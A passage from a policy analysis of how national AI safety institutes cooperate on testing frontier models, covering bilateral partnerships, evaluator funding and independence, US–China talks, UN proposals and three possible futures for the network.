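The UK–Canada partnership goes furthest on standards. The two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of security practices. If recognition extended to test results, Larch's developer could run one hacking test and use the result in both countries. But the Cabinet Office mentions recognising practices, not results, and the two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. This is sensible for information about cyberattacks, but it leaves the partnership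 partly reliant on a channel shared with Washington.

The Australian agreement is more about building capacity. Australia's institute is new, and ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes plans for joint research and new approaches to measuring risk. British staff could pass on what they have learned from testing more than 30 models, but they may not be able to share the models, since UK AISI has them only with the developers' consent.

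Germany's institute could add a large economy to the Network, but much about it is undecided. Four cities want to host it. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models and leave regulation to others, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, employment and health care. Wählisch thinks it is more important to settle which authority can demand corrective action when the institute finds a serious danger. Germany would also have to decide whether to join the Network in its own right, as France has, or work through the EU AI Office.

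Canada's proposed board would resemble the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would test whether models do what they are supposed to do. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed it with his G7 counterparts in September, but it had not launched by then.

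Money is not the main obstacle to any of this. UK AISI spends about $88 million a year. If Canada, Australia, Germany and France each spent $10 million, which was typical for a Network member in 2024, the five countries would have about $128 million, more than eight times the US centre's funds for 2026. But more money would not give them access to a model whose developer refuses to share it.

### Independent evaluators and who pays them

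Private evaluators could supply much of the missing expertise, and some already test models before release. METR and SecureBio are American, so a US government that objects to sharing models with foreigners has less reason to restrict their access. British evaluators such as Apollo Research could face the same restrictions as UK AISI.

The developer being tested is often the customer most willing to pay. Suppose an evaluator does ten tests a year at £500,000 each, four of them for Larch's developer. A harsh report could cost the evaluator 40% of its income. Even honest staff could choose a narrower test or accept four days when they need twenty. A government could pay instead, but the next government may cut the budget. Donors can pay for a few tests but probably not for every new version of every frontier model.

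A fee that all developers pay into a common fund would make evaluators less dependent on the developers they assess. If an independent body chose the evaluator for each model, no developer could punish a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator. Someone would still have to set the fee and choose the evaluators, and developers could refuse to pay unless a law required it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help define what evaluators of critical systems must be able to do, and that the UK's national accreditation service certify those that qualify. This addresses evaluators' competence more than their independence from developers. An accreditation scheme could cover both if it required evaluators to disclose what share of their income comes from each developer.

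Developers have also considered testing one another. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to a report in The Information summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, but it also has a commercial interest in the findings. Two rivals might both prefer mild reports if each knows the other will test it next.

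### American talks with China

The United States has begun to discuss some of the Network's subjects with China, which is not a member. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel is more cautious, because earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes.

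In September the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They left out two of the most contentious issues, export controls on AI chips and Chinese companies' copying of American models. The American international broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

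Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States and China would use the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

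Neither account mentions an agreement on test methods. The White House had not published its account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so officials may have agreed on more than they announced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An exchange on test methods would help the Network if both governments published what they agreed on. If they kept it secret, the Network and the two governments could adopt incompatible methods, such as different numbers of attempts at each task, and get very different scores for the same model.

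### The United Nations

The United Nations is open to every country the Network leaves out. Its Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 researchers, published a first assessment on 1 July 2026, and its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva a week later. Finlay (2026), who led one of the Geneva sessions, argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* for linking the institutes' work to the panel so that more countries have a say in what testers measure. She cites civil aviation, where a UN agency replaced a patchwork of national rules starting in 1944. The comparison is limited because governments control the runways where foreign airliners land, but a model can answer questions from servers on another continent.

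In September, 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain thresholds. The signatories included Canada, Germany and South Africa (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In October, about 400 scientists also called for a body that would set rules on containing models under test and keep a register of serious incidents.

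Such an institution would still need the Network's technical work. To decide whether Larch had crossed a threshold, it would need a test that governments trust, and the Network has not yet agreed on one for agents. Having an institution ready to use the test could give the Network a reason to finish it.

### Whether to admit China or more developing countries

The main argument for admitting China is that its developers make some of the strongest open-weight models, so a method they ignore covers only part of the market. China and the United States also have some common ground. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* points out that both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI's dangers and have agreed to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons.

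However, a detailed hacking test can reveal what its designers are able to detect, and members would be reluctant to show that to a rival. The United States might leave, since it gives countering "authoritarian influence" as one reason for taking part. An eleventh member with very different interests would also make consensus harder to reach.

Chinese membership would bring less than it seems. Chinese testers can already read the Network's published guidance, and the members can test Chinese open-weight models without permission. China could offer early access to its closed models and reports of its own incidents, but the current members have not promised these even to each other. A separate technical exchange on published methods would provide much of the benefit with less risk, and could include a joint test of one open model, like the 2024 pilot.

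The case for including more developing countries is stronger. In the pilot, the model did far worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The Atlantic Council argues that methods from a handful of countries often miss how models perform elsewhere. It favours regional networks, in which bodies such as the Smart Africa AI Council would contribute to common international baselines. Many of these countries have few people who can test frontier models, but the languages exercise was also short of reviewers who spoke each language and knew the local law, and a country can supply those without a large institute. India would be an even easier candidate because, according to Wählisch, it already has an institute.

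More members would slow decisions that need everyone's consent. The Network could avoid this by letting new countries join particular exercises before they get a say in all its guidance.

### Three possible futures

| Future | Signs that it is happening |
|---|---|
| A technical network with a quiet United States | Guidance on agents appears in all ten members' names; American staff attend but publish nothing for the Network; UK AISI keeps its early access |
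| A core of willing members | Two institutes accept each other's results; several test the same closed model without the US centre; members propose a standard together; Germany or India joins an exercise |
| Separate blocs | Washington again asks developers to withhold models from allies; the United States and China agree on tests that others can't see; trade or security agreements prescribe rival methods |

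The first future is closest to the present. The Network's last known meeting was in Seoul, and its latest known joint document is the guidance completed there, which the Australian Department of Industry published on its own website on 24 July. That guidance took about seven months from the San Diego meeting. If the planned guidance on agents hasn't appeared by autumn 2027, twice that long after Seoul, the Network will look stalled. If the United States stayed quiet, the harm would be limited, because the other members can write and test methods without it. They would still know little about the newest models unless developers and the US government let them see more.

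A core of willing members could move faster and go further because it wouldn't need the compromises required for consensus among ten. The agreements between Britain, Canada and Australia, and perhaps the Paris Call, are early steps towards such a core, but none of them yet commits one government to accept another's test. One government actually doing so would be better evidence of progress than several more declarations. The core would also need the EU AI Office to have much effect on developers, because the other institutes mostly can't compel them to act. Forming it wouldn't require a break with the United States, which could keep attending the Network's meetings while the others did more together.

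Separate blocs would be the worst outcome for a common standard. A developer might have to pass different tests for the United States, the European Union and China, and nobody could compare the scores. Britain's 17-day loss of access showed how quickly the United States can put its own review ahead of an ally's, although the reversal suggests that it did not want a lasting split.

In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains under Pax Silica, an American initiative. Six of the Network's ten members signed it: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, the European Union, France and Kenya were not among the signatories listed by VOA. The declaration is about sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and its signatories can still cooperate on testing with countries that did not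 sign. If a later Pax Silica agreement prescribed how its members should test models, the division would extend to the Network's own work.
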